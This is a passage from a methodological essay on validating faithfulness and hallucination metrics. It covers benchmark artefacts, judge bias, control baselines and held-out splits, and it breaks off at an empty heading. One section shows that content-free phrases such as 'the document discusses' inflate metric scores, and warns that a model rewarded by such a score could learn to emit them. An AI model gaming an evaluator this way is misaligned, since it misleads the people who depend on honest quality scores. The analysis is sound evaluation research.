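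Keeping the training and test portions separate prevents a metric from memorising the test answers. But both portions contain responses from the same six language models and follow the same labelling scheme, so a metric can learn which mistakes those models make and how the annotators treated borderline cases. The trained classifiers of Nahum and colleagues had the same advantage, and they agreed with wrong labels more often than chance would explain. Labels can also be assigned without annotators, and if word overlap with a reference answer determines them, metrics that count overlapping words gain an advantage.

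The HHEM results do not show how much the sharing helped. When judging whole summaries, version 2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 64.4% on RAGTruth, 11 points above version 1.0. It also gained 13 points on the meeting summaries in TofuEval and lost 2 points on AggreFact, a collection of news summaries. The TofuEval gain suggests that the new version was better in general. But Vectara keeps the rest of its training data confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether that data overlaps with TofuEval. To measure the benefit of sharing, a developer would have to train the detector twice, with and without the RAGTruth examples, and compare the difference in scores on RAGTruth with the difference on other datasets.

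### The same model as writer and judge

Language models now write many training and test examples, and they also grade the results. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the writer and the judge are related. They count two models as related if both are the same model, if one is a fine-tuned version of the other or was trained on its output, or if both belong to the same family, such as GPT.

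In the main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They used each set of answers to train separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. These student models then answered questions from two general benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged which student's answers were better.

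Let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge. Li and colleagues compare the win rate that a student receives from its own teacher with its average under both judges:

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

PLS(i, j) = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges but in only 40% when Gemini judges. If there are no ties, Gemini's student also wins 60% when its own teacher judges and 40% when GPT-4o does. Each student's average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is a fifth higher than that, so the preference leakage score (PLS) is 20%.

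For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score over the two benchmarks was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. But for GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% and 1.7%, so having the same model as teacher and judge does not always produce a bias. The score compares the two judges with each other, without human verdicts, so it cannot show which judge was wrong.

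Li and colleagues also mixed the related model's answers with text from other sources and found that the bias grew with the related model's share. The bias was strongest in the smallest student models. They suggest that small models mainly pick up repeated surface features, such as formatting, which the judge then rewards.

The related models in this experiment wrote the students' training data, whereas in many faithfulness benchmarks a model writes the test examples, as ChatGPT did for the hallucinated answers in HaluEval. The effect of sharing that model on a metric's score then depends on who wrote the faithful examples. If people wrote them, the model's style becomes an artefact that a classifier trained on similar pairs can learn to flag. If the same model is prompted as a judge and rates its own style more highly, it could do worse, because the unfaithful texts are in that style. If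 one model wrote both classes under similar instructions, its style would not reveal the label, and sharing that model would matter less.

### What model-written tests lose

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, examined whether model-written test items can replace human-written ones. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading-comprehension benchmarks, CondaQA (reasoning about negation) and DROP (reasoning about quantities). After the team had improved the prompts over several rounds, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the new CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the new DROP questions valid, meaning they followed the original instructions for question writers.

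Sixteen researchers and doctoral students in language processing then compared human-written and generated items without knowing which was which. They rated the generated questions valid at least as often as the human-written ones. For CondaQA, they rated 64.5% of the generated questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%.

They were also easier. The table gives scores for five models on DROP questions and on CondaQA "bundles", in which a model gets credit only if it answers a question correctly for a passage and three edited versions of it.

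| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated | CondaQA bundles, human-written | CondaQA bundles, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

Every model gained at least 16 points on DROP. Part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which removes confusing questions. The original DROP, by contrast, accepted a question only if an earlier model could not answer it.

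Llama ranked first on the human-written CondaQA bundles and last on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated benchmarks cannot reliably replace human-written ones, even when the only aim is to rank models. The evidence for this reversal is thin, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 human-written and 44 generated bundles. At that size, each score has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and Llama's 14.8-point fall is about 1.4 times the standard error of that difference.

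The three OpenAI models gained on the generated bundles and the two others lost ground, as would be expected if GPT-4 Turbo's items suited related models. This pattern does not appear on DROP, where Llama gained 24.1 points, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo itself. The DROP results suggest that the questions were easier for all the models, which would push a benchmark towards saturation even if no metric shared anything with the model that wrote the questions.

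These benchmarks test reading comprehension, so the effect may be larger or smaller for faithfulness. Even so, a developer who checks only whether generated examples have correct labels would not notice if the examples were too easy.

### Test items chosen by the metrics' own behaviour

Benchmark makers can also use existing metrics to choose which examples to include, as Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) did deliberately in *FaithBench*. They ran five detectors (True-NLI, TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as prompted judges) on summaries that ten language models had written for Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. They called a summary challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and considered only passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging.

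Eleven annotators then marked unsupported text in the summaries, with at least two annotators per summary. After removing faulty source passages, Bao and colleagues had 660 labelled summaries of 66 passages. They wanted to spend the annotators' time on difficult cases, because automatic detectors can already find obvious hallucinations.

Selecting texts on which detectors disagree pushes those detectors' accuracy towards 50%. With two detectors, average accuracy on the selected texts is exactly 50%, however good the detectors are, because one is right and the other is wrong whenever they disagree. With five detectors, the average depends on how evenly they split. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their average accuracy is 70% on texts where at least one disagrees with the rest, and 56% on texts where they split three to two.

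Detectors scored close to 50% on FaithBench. The five used to select the items had an average balanced accuracy of 51.5%, ranging from 44.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 56.3% for GPT-4o. These figures don't measure accuracy on ordinary summaries, and Bao and colleagues warn that the detector rankings apply only to challenging samples.

Selection does not seem to explain all of the difficulty. Three versions of MiniCheck, which were not used to select the summaries, scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. Either MiniCheck shares the weaknesses of the detectors that were used, or the summaries are hard for most methods of this kind.

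Later results suggest the same. When Tamber and colleagues retested HHEM-2.1-Open, it scored 52.6% on whole summaries but 66.7% when a language model first split each summary into claims. Splitting also raised the scores of two sizes of AlignScore, a detector that had no part in the selection, by 9.3 and 12.5 points. HHEM's gain therefore doesn't show that it escaped the penalty by working differently from how it did during selection. Splitting probably helps because the summaries contain small unsupported additions that are easier to see one claim at a time.

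This kind of selection delays saturation because low scores leave room for new methods to improve. It also makes comparisons unfair, because a new detector that is no better than the old ones may outscore them only because nobody used its mistakes to choose the items.

### Examples from the benchmark in the prompt

Tamber and colleagues used FaithBench to test their own method, FaithJudge. FaithJudge gives a prompted judge the source article, the summary to be graded, and other summaries of the same article that people have annotated. The annotations show which passages are unsupported, what the article says at that point, and how serious the annotators considered each problem.

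Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge on a version of FaithBench with 75 articles and ten summaries of each. They gave the judge nine annotated summaries of an article and asked it to grade the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini (high reasoning) as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The same model scored at most 68.8% without annotated summaries.

The annotations give FaithJudge information that the other detectors lack. Suppose an article mentions an award but not its year, and three of the nine annotated summaries include a year marked as invented. If the tenth summary also gives a year, the annotations already indicate that this detail is missing from the article. They also show how these annotators treat borderline claims and whether most summaries of the article contain errors.

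This changes what the 15-point gap means. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, scored 71.9% with the annotated summaries, more than o3-mini scored without them. That result does not show that Qwen2.5 7B is the better judge of faithfulness, and FaithJudge's 84.0% does not show that it would beat other detectors on an article nobody has annotated. The annotations also did not help every model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.8% with them and 60.9% without.

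Some of the improvement may come from having worked examples of any kind. Nine worked examples helped o1 on ClearFacts even though they came from other data. To separate the causes, a researcher could give FaithJudge nine annotated summaries of other articles. Any further gain from using summaries of the same article would measure the value of local information. A baseline that gives the tenth summary the most common label among the other nine, without reading it, would show how well those labels alone predict the tenth.

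Tamber and colleagues' design is reasonable for their purpose. They want to rank new language models on a fixed set of articles, and having people annotate every new summary would be slow and expensive. Annotated summaries of those articles will always be available, and leaving one out imitates scoring a summary from a new model. They also state that the method needs annotations for the same articles.

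The rankings give some support to this case. Ten language models form 45 pairs, and counting all types of hallucination, FaithJudge ordered six of those pairs differently from the human annotations. Vectara's existing leaderboard, which uses HHEM, ordered 16 differently. FaithJudge also had higher balanced accuracy than the same judge without annotations on three RAGTruth tasks, with 84.9% compared with 80.3% on summaries, 85.4% compared with 81.6% on question answering, and 85.1% compared with 75.1% on descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

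The test is still easier than the intended use because the nine annotated summaries can include one from the same family as the model under test. FaithBench includes two GPT models and two Llama models. If models in the same family make similar mistakes, the annotations will help more than they would for an unfamiliar model. Leaving out every summary from that family would make the test stricter.

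The headline figure also leaves out the hardest cases. Tamber and colleagues removed 151 of the 750 summaries because their worst problem was "benign" (unsupported but true or harmless) or "questionable". When they counted such summaries as unfaithful, on the slightly smaller set used for their leaderboard, FaithJudge scored 77.6% and the judge without annotations scored 65.2%, a lead of 12.4 points, which is still large but down from 15.2.

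### Auditing a validation

Someone judging a validation can find shared construction by listing everything that went into the metric and everything that went into the benchmark, then comparing the lists. One team built both the MiniCheck metric and the LLM-AggreFact benchmark but made them in different ways, which makes the pair a useful contrast with FaithJudge.

Tang and colleagues produced MiniCheck's training examples by two methods. In one, GPT-3.5 breaks a human-written claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 then writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For the fact that a bridge opened in 1932, these could be "Work on the bridge began in 1928" and "It opened four years later". GPT-4 turns the sentences into a document that supports the claim. If one sentence is left out, the document probably does not support the claim, and GPT-4 checks that the missing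 fact cannot be worked out from what remains.

The other method starts with a human-written document. GPT-4 summarises parts of it, and the researchers remove one sentence at a time from the document and check automatically which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an entailment dataset.

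The original LLM-AggreFact combined ten existing human-labeled datasets and excluded any in which someone had inserted errors into the claims. The table compares how both metrics were built with how their benchmarks were built. For MiniCheck, it covers the 770-million-parameter version from 2024.

| Element | MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact | FaithJudge on FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts | Unclear: both use human-written documents, so a text search should check for overlap | Shared: the annotated summaries and the test summary describe the same article |
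| Generator | Partly shared: GPT models helped write the training data and some of the test claims | Partly shared: the annotated summaries may come from relatives of the model under test |
| Editing rule | Not shared: training removes evidence from documents, and the benchmark has no inserted errors | None: the summaries are unedited model output |
| Labeller | Not shared: automatic checks for training, people for the benchmark | Shared: the same group of annotators |
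| Item selection | Not shared: the benchmark combines existing datasets | Partly shared: two OpenAI models helped select the items, and o3-mini has the same developer |
| Training data | Not shared: synthetic examples and ANLI | Unclear: FaithJudge adds no training, but o3-mini's own training data is not public |
| Prompt examples | None | Shared: nine annotated summaries of the test article |
| Threshold | Not shared: fixed at 0.5 for all datasets | None: the judge gives a verdict directly |
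| Judge model | Not shared: MiniCheck's base model, Flan-T5, had no role in making the benchmark | Partly shared: o3-mini became the standard judge after scoring best of six models on FaithBench |

A shared element inflates a metric's score if it helps predict the label, so the number of shared elements does not measure the inflation. GPT models wrote text for both MiniCheck's training data and some of its test data, but their style should not help much if the supported and unsupported test claims come from the same models. The annotated summaries in FaithJudge's prompt matter more because they contain direct evidence about the text the judge has to grade.

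Many earlier studies chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using labelled validation examples from that dataset. Tang and colleagues report scores with and without this tuning. It raised the balanced accuracy of SummaC-CV, an older entailment metric, from 62.1% to 71.3%, but raised MiniCheck's only from 74.7% to 75.1%. A user with no labelled examples would have to rely on the untuned scores.

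MiniCheck's audit makes its result more convincing. MiniCheck scored 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, but only 59.9% without the synthetic training examples. The benchmark does not use the method that produced those examples, so the improvement is unlikely to come from recognising an editing rule. Three of the researchers checked 80 of the training labels and agreed with 80% of those from one method and 78% of those from the other, so the labels were far from perfect.

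An audit applies to one version of a metric on one version of a benchmark. Seo and colleagues say that Llama 3.1 405B generated the synthetic training data for the later 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. It was also one of four models they used to find doubtful labels when they made ClearFacts. Their corrections could therefore have favoured a classifier trained on Llama's output, but MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth, so any such advantage was smaller than the other effects of the cleaning.

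Llama 3.1 405B helped to select the labels in ClearFacts. It also wrote the additional training examples for Seo and colleagues' own classifier, ClearCheck, and supplied the verdicts that ClearCheck learned to imitate. ClearCheck had a macro F1 of 83.8 on ClearFacts, compared with 81.1 for a version trained only on ANLI. It gained 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on Hover, where claims require several steps of reasoning, but no more than 1 point on the other datasets. The additional examples were designed to teach such reasoning, while imitating Llama's general habits should have raised scores across the benchmark. The pattern therefore favours a real improvement, although a test on labels that Llama had not helped to select would be stronger evidence.

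## Running baselines that should fail

An audit shows what a metric and its benchmark share, but not how much the sharing raises the score. Control baselines help measure this. A control lacks something needed to judge faithfulness, such as the source, so it should score at chance. If it does much better, a metric could also do well on the benchmark without judging faithfulness.

### Choosing the controls

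Researchers should run several controls, because each can expose a different weakness in the benchmark.

| Control | Information it uses | What a score above chance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The output without its source | Unfaithful outputs have a recognisable style or make implausible claims |
| Source only | The source without the output | Some sources have more unfaithful outputs than others |
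| Length | The number of words in the output | The way the examples were made affected their length |
| Word overlap | The share of the output's words that occur in the source | Unfaithful outputs depart further from the source's wording |
| Shuffled labels | Everything the metric uses, but with random labels | Information about the test labels leaked into the metric |

The word-overlap control uses the source but doesn't account for how the words relate. If a source reports that the minister accused the banker, the sentence "The banker accused the minister" has perfect overlap but is unfaithful. For metrics of reasoning faithfulness, the correctness of the model's answer can serve as a control.

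Researchers should train the text-only and source-only classifiers on the same examples as the metric, so that they can learn the same artefacts, and score them on the same test split. Length and word overlap need no training, but the researcher has to decide beforehand, on separate data, whether a high value counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. Reversing the ranking turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so choosing the direction after seeing the test labels makes a control look stronger than it is.

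For the shuffled-label control, the researcher shuffles all the labels and repeats the whole procedure, including training and tuning. The AUROC should average 0.5 over many shuffles. A higher average means the procedure uses the test labels somewhere. Shuffling only the test labels after training cannot detect this, because any fixed set of scores averages 0.5 against random labels.

A control can beat chance even when the benchmark is sound. Invented claims are often implausible, so a careful reader might suspect them without seeing the source, in ordinary use as well as in a test. But if a metric gets its score this way, the score is not evidence that it compares the text with the source.

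### Comparing the metric with the best control

The metric's margin over the best control matters more than its distance from 0.5. Suppose a benchmark has 500 texts, half of them unfaithful. The metric has an AUROC of 0.83 and the best control, a text-only classifier, has 0.78. Their standard errors are about 0.018 and 0.021. Because both methods grade the same texts, their scores are correlated. If the correlation is r, the standard error of the margin is

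SE(margin) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ ).

With r = 0.4, the standard error is 0.021, and the 95% interval for the margin runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. The metric beats the control, but perhaps only slightly. With 100 texts, the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.14, so the metric might be no better than the control.

A paired bootstrap gives this interval without estimating r. If there are several controls, the researcher should reselect the best one in each resample, because which control scores best depends partly on chance.

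### Control metrics in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate translation metrics already use controls. The annual WMT competition ranks metrics by how well their scores agree with human judgements of translations. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports a ranking of 26 metrics that includes three controls, called sentinel metrics. Their developers trained them on human ratings from earlier years, but one uses only the translation, one only the source text, and one only a human reference translation.

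The best metric had an average agreement of 0.725. The translation-only control came twelfth with 0.650. It shared a rank with CometKiwi (0.640), an established metric that uses both the source and the translation, and ranked above BERTScore (0.617) and BLEU (0.589), which compare the translation with a reference. The source-only and reference-only controls came last with 0.513. The translation-only control's score was about 65% of the way from the lowest to the highest, even though it used neither the source nor a reference.

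Fluent translations are often more accurate, so this control uses a somewhat useful cue. But CometKiwi's score alone is weak evidence that the metric compares the translation with the source.

Controls can also test how researchers measure agreement. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares several agreement measures and checks where each one ranks the sentinel controls, which should be low. The translation-only control ranked anywhere from sixth to sixteenth. The source-only control gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot tell a good translation from a bad one. One measure ranked it thirteenth, and three others ranked it twenty-fifth. The measure that ranked it thirteenth probably rewards metrics for recognising sentences that are hard to translate.

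Faithfulness benchmarks can have the same problem if some sources lead to more errors than others. Comparing only outputs that share a source removes the problem, and a control that uses only the source then scores exactly 0.5.

### How HaluEval was made

Control baselines have attracted attention in hallucination detection largely because of *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 35,000 examples. People labeled 5,000 ChatGPT replies to general requests, and ChatGPT wrote hallucinated versions of 30,000 existing answers, dialogue replies and summaries.

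The question-answering part uses 10,000 questions from an existing dataset, HotpotQA, each with background text and a correct answer. ChatGPT was told to write a plausible wrong answer by contradicting the background text, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, or drawing a conclusion that the text does not support. It wrote two wrong answers to each question, under different styles of instruction, and then chose the more plausible one. For example, one question asks for the political party of the man who opened a building in 1972. The correct answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party".

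ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers but not the correct ones, so a text-only control could detect its style. The instructions also allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the correct one, so length is an obvious control to run.

In their own tests, Li, Cheng and colleagues showed each model one answer per question, either the correct one or the hallucinated one, chosen at random. ChatGPT classified 62.6% of the answers correctly and GPT-3 49.2%. When they also gave ChatGPT the correct answer for comparison, its accuracy fell to 49.2%. Both models evidently made little use of any artefacts in the answers.

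### PARALLAX

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that artefacts explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 detectors, most of which use a model's internal states, on six collections of questions and responses. The study covers 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but they used all 22 detectors only with Llama 3.3 70B. For the other 11 models, they report results for four detectors on two collections.

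Their control measures how similar a hallucinated answer is to the reference answer. It represents each answer as a list of word weights, with rarer words weighted more heavily (TF-IDF), and calculates the cosine between the two lists:

score = cos( tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer) ).

The table shows the control's AUROC and results for Llama 3.3 70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT is a classifier trained on how the model's internal state changes between layers. SAPLMA, a detector from 2023, is a classifier trained on the internal state at a single layer.

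| Collection | Control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | Highest detector | Detectors at 0.60 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 15 of 22 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 20 of 22 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 19 of 22 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 12 of 22 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 5 of 21 |
| RAGTruth | none | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

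Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the prompts for the first four collections contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer, a setup they call teacher forcing. They describe HaluBench and RAGTruth as live generation, where the model responds freely and the labels come afterwards. An overview figure shows the control at about 0.50 on both, but their results table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth.

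They flag a result as a likely artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. They chose 0.05 because it exceeds the average half-width of their confidence intervals, 0.024. But that half-width measures the uncertainty of a single score, and the threshold applies to the difference between two scores. The intervals may also be too narrow. Their widths match what all 500 HaluBench examples would give, but the paper describes testing on a held-out fifth of each collection. With 100 examples, the intervals would be more than twice as wide.

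#### The detector that scored 1.00

One detector reached 1.00 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu computed it from the benchmark's own answer pairs. For each question, they subtracted the model's internal state for the hallucinated answer from its state for the correct one. They averaged these differences to get a direction v:

v = (1/N) × Σ [ h(prompt, correct answer) − h(prompt, hallucinated answer) ]

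where h is the internal state and N is the number of pairs. The detector's score for a response is the cosine between its internal state and v.

Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers, including a difference in style, ends up in v. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, GPT-4 wrote the MedHallu pairs with the reference answer in view, so v captures how closely the wording agrees with the reference. The published formula also does not exclude test questions from the average. If v includes them, each test pair helps define the direction used to score it.

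This detector beat the control by 0.29, so it would have passed the 0.05 rule. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flagged it anyway because they knew how it worked. A control tests only for the cue it uses, so beating it does not rule out other artefacts.

#### What the control shows

The published control formula gives one number for each pair of answers. If both answers in a pair were test examples, they would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5, so the actual calculation must differ. Most likely, the control compares each tested answer with the reference. A correct answer identical to the reference would then have a similarity of 1, and a wrong answer with different words would score lower.

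On this reading, the control has the correct answers as a reference, so it could score close to 1 even if the wrong answers matched the correct ones in length, style and plausibility. The 0.98 on HaluEval is therefore not evidence of an artefact in the answers. A text-only classifier without the reference would have tested for such an artefact.

The control is more relevant if the detector's model also has the correct answer in its prompt, since the model can then compare the response with it. HaluEval's main tests showed models one answer at a time. Li, Cheng and colleagues added the correct answer to the prompt only in their comparison experiment with ChatGPT. *CHORD* (2026), which also uses the question-answering part, stores the two answers separately and never shows the hallucinated one to the model. PARALLAX therefore casts doubt only on HaluEval results from prompts with both answers.

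A further test of DRIFT provides the best evidence that the format matters. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced HaluEval's answers with freely generated responses, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. But this change also altered who wrote the answers and what kinds of mistakes they contained. Keeping the same answers and removing only the answer pair from the prompt would isolate the effect of the format.

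#### Who wrote the responses

"Live generation" also seems a doubtful label for the other two collections. The study reports only one set of counts for each collection, with 250 hallucinated and 250 correct responses for HaluBench, and 153 hallucinated and 347 correct for RAGTruth. If the 12 models had written their own HaluBench responses, the counts would have differed between models. RAGTruth's human labels apply to existing responses by six earlier language models, so a new response from Llama 3.3 would have no human label.

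The detectors therefore seem to have used Llama's internal states while it processed text it had not written. A detector meant to pick up a model's uncertainty about its own answer might fail in this setting and still work in normal use. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having each tested model write its own responses, which GPT-4o-mini then labels with the help of reference answers. The drawback is that the labels depend on another model's judgement.

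HaluBench also seems to resemble HaluEval more than the division into two groups suggests. A version of DRIFT trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.73 on HaluBench but only 0.51 on RAGTruth. Some of HaluBench's items come from HaluEval, which may explain part of the difference.

#### Conflicts in the results

Several of the paper's claims do not match its tables. According to the text, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the scores in the main table range from 0.39 to 0.78. The conclusion gives 0.91 as the leading result on HaluBench, although another of the paper's detectors scored 0.97 and passed the validation checks. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

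Hussain and Kantarcioglu also say that the control explains 81% of the variation in detectors' scores on the first four collections. The control has only one score per collection, so it cannot explain why detectors differ on the same collection. These differences account for about 95% of the variance among the 88 scores in the main table, which leaves at most about 5% for the control to explain. The 81% may refer to a subset of detectors, but they do not identify one.

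Their shuffled-label check adds little, because they shuffled only the test labels, after the detectors had been trained. They also applied the 0.05 rule unevenly. DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval is only 0.02 below the control, yet they did not flag it and listed it as the best artefact-free result.

This leniency favours their own detector, but other results do not. Across the 12 models, DRIFT and the older SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, and SAPLMA scored higher on TruthfulQA (0.71 compared with 0.67). The study gives good reason to run controls on these collections, but its figures are too inconsistent to show how much of the field's progress is due to artefacts.

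### Shallow features in summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace used a control to sort summaries by difficulty. They trained a small neural network to predict human faithfulness labels from shallow features: word-pair and named-entity overlap with the source, sentence-embedding similarity, the proportions of new words and new sentences, and the length of the source relative to the summary. They then applied the network to summaries and claims from other datasets.

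They called an example easy if the network classified it correctly with high confidence, hard if the network was confidently wrong, and medium if the network's confidence was in the lowest fifth. All six metrics they tested had their highest AUROC on easy examples and did worse on hard ones. The drop was sharpest for QuestEval, a question-answering metric, and SummaC-Conv, an entailment metric. MiniCheck, two other trained metrics and a prompted judge held up better on medium examples but also struggled on hard ones.

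By definition, shallow features point to the correct label on easy examples and to the wrong one on hard examples. A metric whose errors were unrelated to these features should do about equally well on both, so the drop shows a connection. The connection may be indirect, because hard examples also contain more labelling mistakes. Suppose the network is right about 80% of the examples, 5% of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. Then 17% of the labels are wrong where the network disagrees with them, compared with only about 1% where it agrees, so even a perfect metric would appear to do worse on the hard examples.

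Ramprasad and Wallace got more direct evidence by editing summaries. They checked how much each metric's score rose after people minimally corrected unfaithful summaries. They also had a GPT-4 model make changes that should preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms, or simplifying sentences. A good metric's score should rise after the corrections but not change after the other edits.

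QuestEval barely responded to the corrections. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary raised its score on most metrics, often by as much as correcting the error did. The trained metrics MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a summary expressed the same fact with a negation. The prompted judge separated corrections from harmless edits most reliably. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only samples of the edited summaries, so some edits may have introduced real errors.

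#### Raising scores with empty sentences

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores with text that contains no information about the source's content. They found word pairs that were unusually common in the top fifth of summaries by each metric's score, and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. They also wrote a sentence claiming that the summary agrees with the document.

These phrases alone scored on average more than 0.2 points higher than the actual summaries under SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as a factual correction did. For these metrics, that was often more than the gain from using a stronger language model to write the summary. The prompted judge's scores hardly changed.

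In one example, chosen because the change in score was large, MiniCheck gave the claim that water has "structural memory" a score of 0.005. Adding "The document discusses" raised the score to 0.49, just below MiniCheck's usual threshold of 0.5.

These phrases are unlike normal summaries, and adding one to every summary would not change the AUROC if it raised all the scores equally. The risk is greater for a developer who uses the score as a training reward, because a model could learn to produce such phrases.

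### Testing whether a metric uses the cue

A high control score shows that a cue is available, but a metric may not use it. On HaluEval, the PARALLAX control scored 0.98, while 15 of the 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.58. Those detectors gained little or nothing from whatever cue the control used.

Rejecting every metric that fails to beat the control would also discard some good ones. In the earlier model with two cues, a metric that detected real errors but ignored the artefact scored 0.20 below one that used only the artefact.

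As a follow-up, a researcher can check whether the metric's scores correlate with the cue among texts with the same label. If the cue is length, the researcher correlates length with score separately for the faithful and unfaithful texts. In the two-cue model with f = 1, this correlation is 0.93 for a metric that uses the artefact and 0 for one that ignores it. In real data, a correlation could have another cause, since longer texts may be harder to judge.

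A stronger test changes the cue while keeping faithfulness fixed. For word overlap, this requires four kinds of examples. Suppose the source says, "The minister accused the banker of fraud."

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The minister accused the banker of fraud. | A politician alleged that a financier had cheated. |
| Unfaithful | The banker accused the minister of fraud. | A politician alleged that a financier had resigned. |

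When there are equal numbers of each kind and overlap is distributed the same way for both labels, overlap alone has an AUROC of 0.5. A metric that relies on overlap will accept the false accusation against the minister and flag the faithful paraphrase. People should confirm the labels, because rewording can change the meaning.

The researcher should then rerun all the controls on the new examples, because the editing may have introduced another artefact. For instance, if whoever wrote the paraphrases used longer sentences for the faithful ones, length would now predict the label.

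## Testing on data held out from the metric's development

Controls detect only the cues that a researcher thinks to test. Held-out validation can expose cues that nobody has identified, because it tests the metric on examples that were not used to build, tune or select it. A metric that relies on a quirk of its development data should score lower on data that lacks that quirk. The test can therefore reveal more when the held-out examples differ more from the development data.

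### Levels of separation

The table lists six ways to separate the two sets, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Separation | Sharing it removes | Sharing it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Identical examples | Source documents, generators, editing rules, labelling rules, annotators |
| By source document | Facts and wording specific to a source | Generators, editing rules, labelling rules, annotators |
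| By generating model | The style and typical errors of particular models | Source documents, labelling rules, annotators |
| By dataset | Usually the annotators, labelling rules and editing rules | Any sources or generators that the datasets have in common |
| By domain | Subject matter and conventions of genre | Generators, and labelling rules if one team labelled both domains |
| Collected after the metric was frozen | Tuning and selection on the test examples | Any generator, rule or annotator used again for the new data |

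A stronger form of separation does not guarantee the weaker ones. Splitting data by the model that generated the summaries can leave summaries of the same article on both sides, and new data made with an old editing rule will contain the same artefact as the old data.

A random split keeps every construction artefact. Suppose a benchmark's makers created unfaithful summaries by inserting a sentence, so that 90% of the unfaithful summaries but only 10% of the faithful ones exceed 60 words. Random assignment ignores length, so these proportions should be about the same in both parts. For any feature A and label y,

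P(A | y, training part) = P(A | y, test part) = P(A | y).

A classifier that flags every summary over 60 words will be right about 90% of the time on both the training and test data. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of that accuracy without lowering it.

Random splits can also put summaries of the same article in both the training and test sets. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article. If a developer randomly assigned 80% of the summaries to the training set, it would contain, on average, 7.2 of the nine other summaries of each test summary's article. A trained metric could then learn which details are missing from that article, the kind of information that FaithJudge receives in its prompt. Developers can prevent this by keeping all summaries of an article in the same set.

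A developer could split the data by generating model, training on responses from five of the six models in RAGTruth and testing on the sixth. Holding out a whole model family is a stricter test. The age of the models also matters. Ramprasad and Wallace warn that metrics validated on summaries from older, fine-tuned models may not work as well on current language models, whose summaries contain different errors.

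Datasets with different names can still overlap. AggreFact and RAGTruth both include summaries of CNN/Daily Mail stories, so a developer who trains on one and tests on the other should search for shared articles.

Freezing a metric means fixing the model version, prompt, worked examples, threshold and method of splitting text into claims before anyone collects the test data. For a prompted judge on a commercial service, this requires a dated model version, because the provider may otherwise change the model between development and testing. Documents published after that version's training cutoff cannot have been in its training data.

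### What changes from one dataset to another

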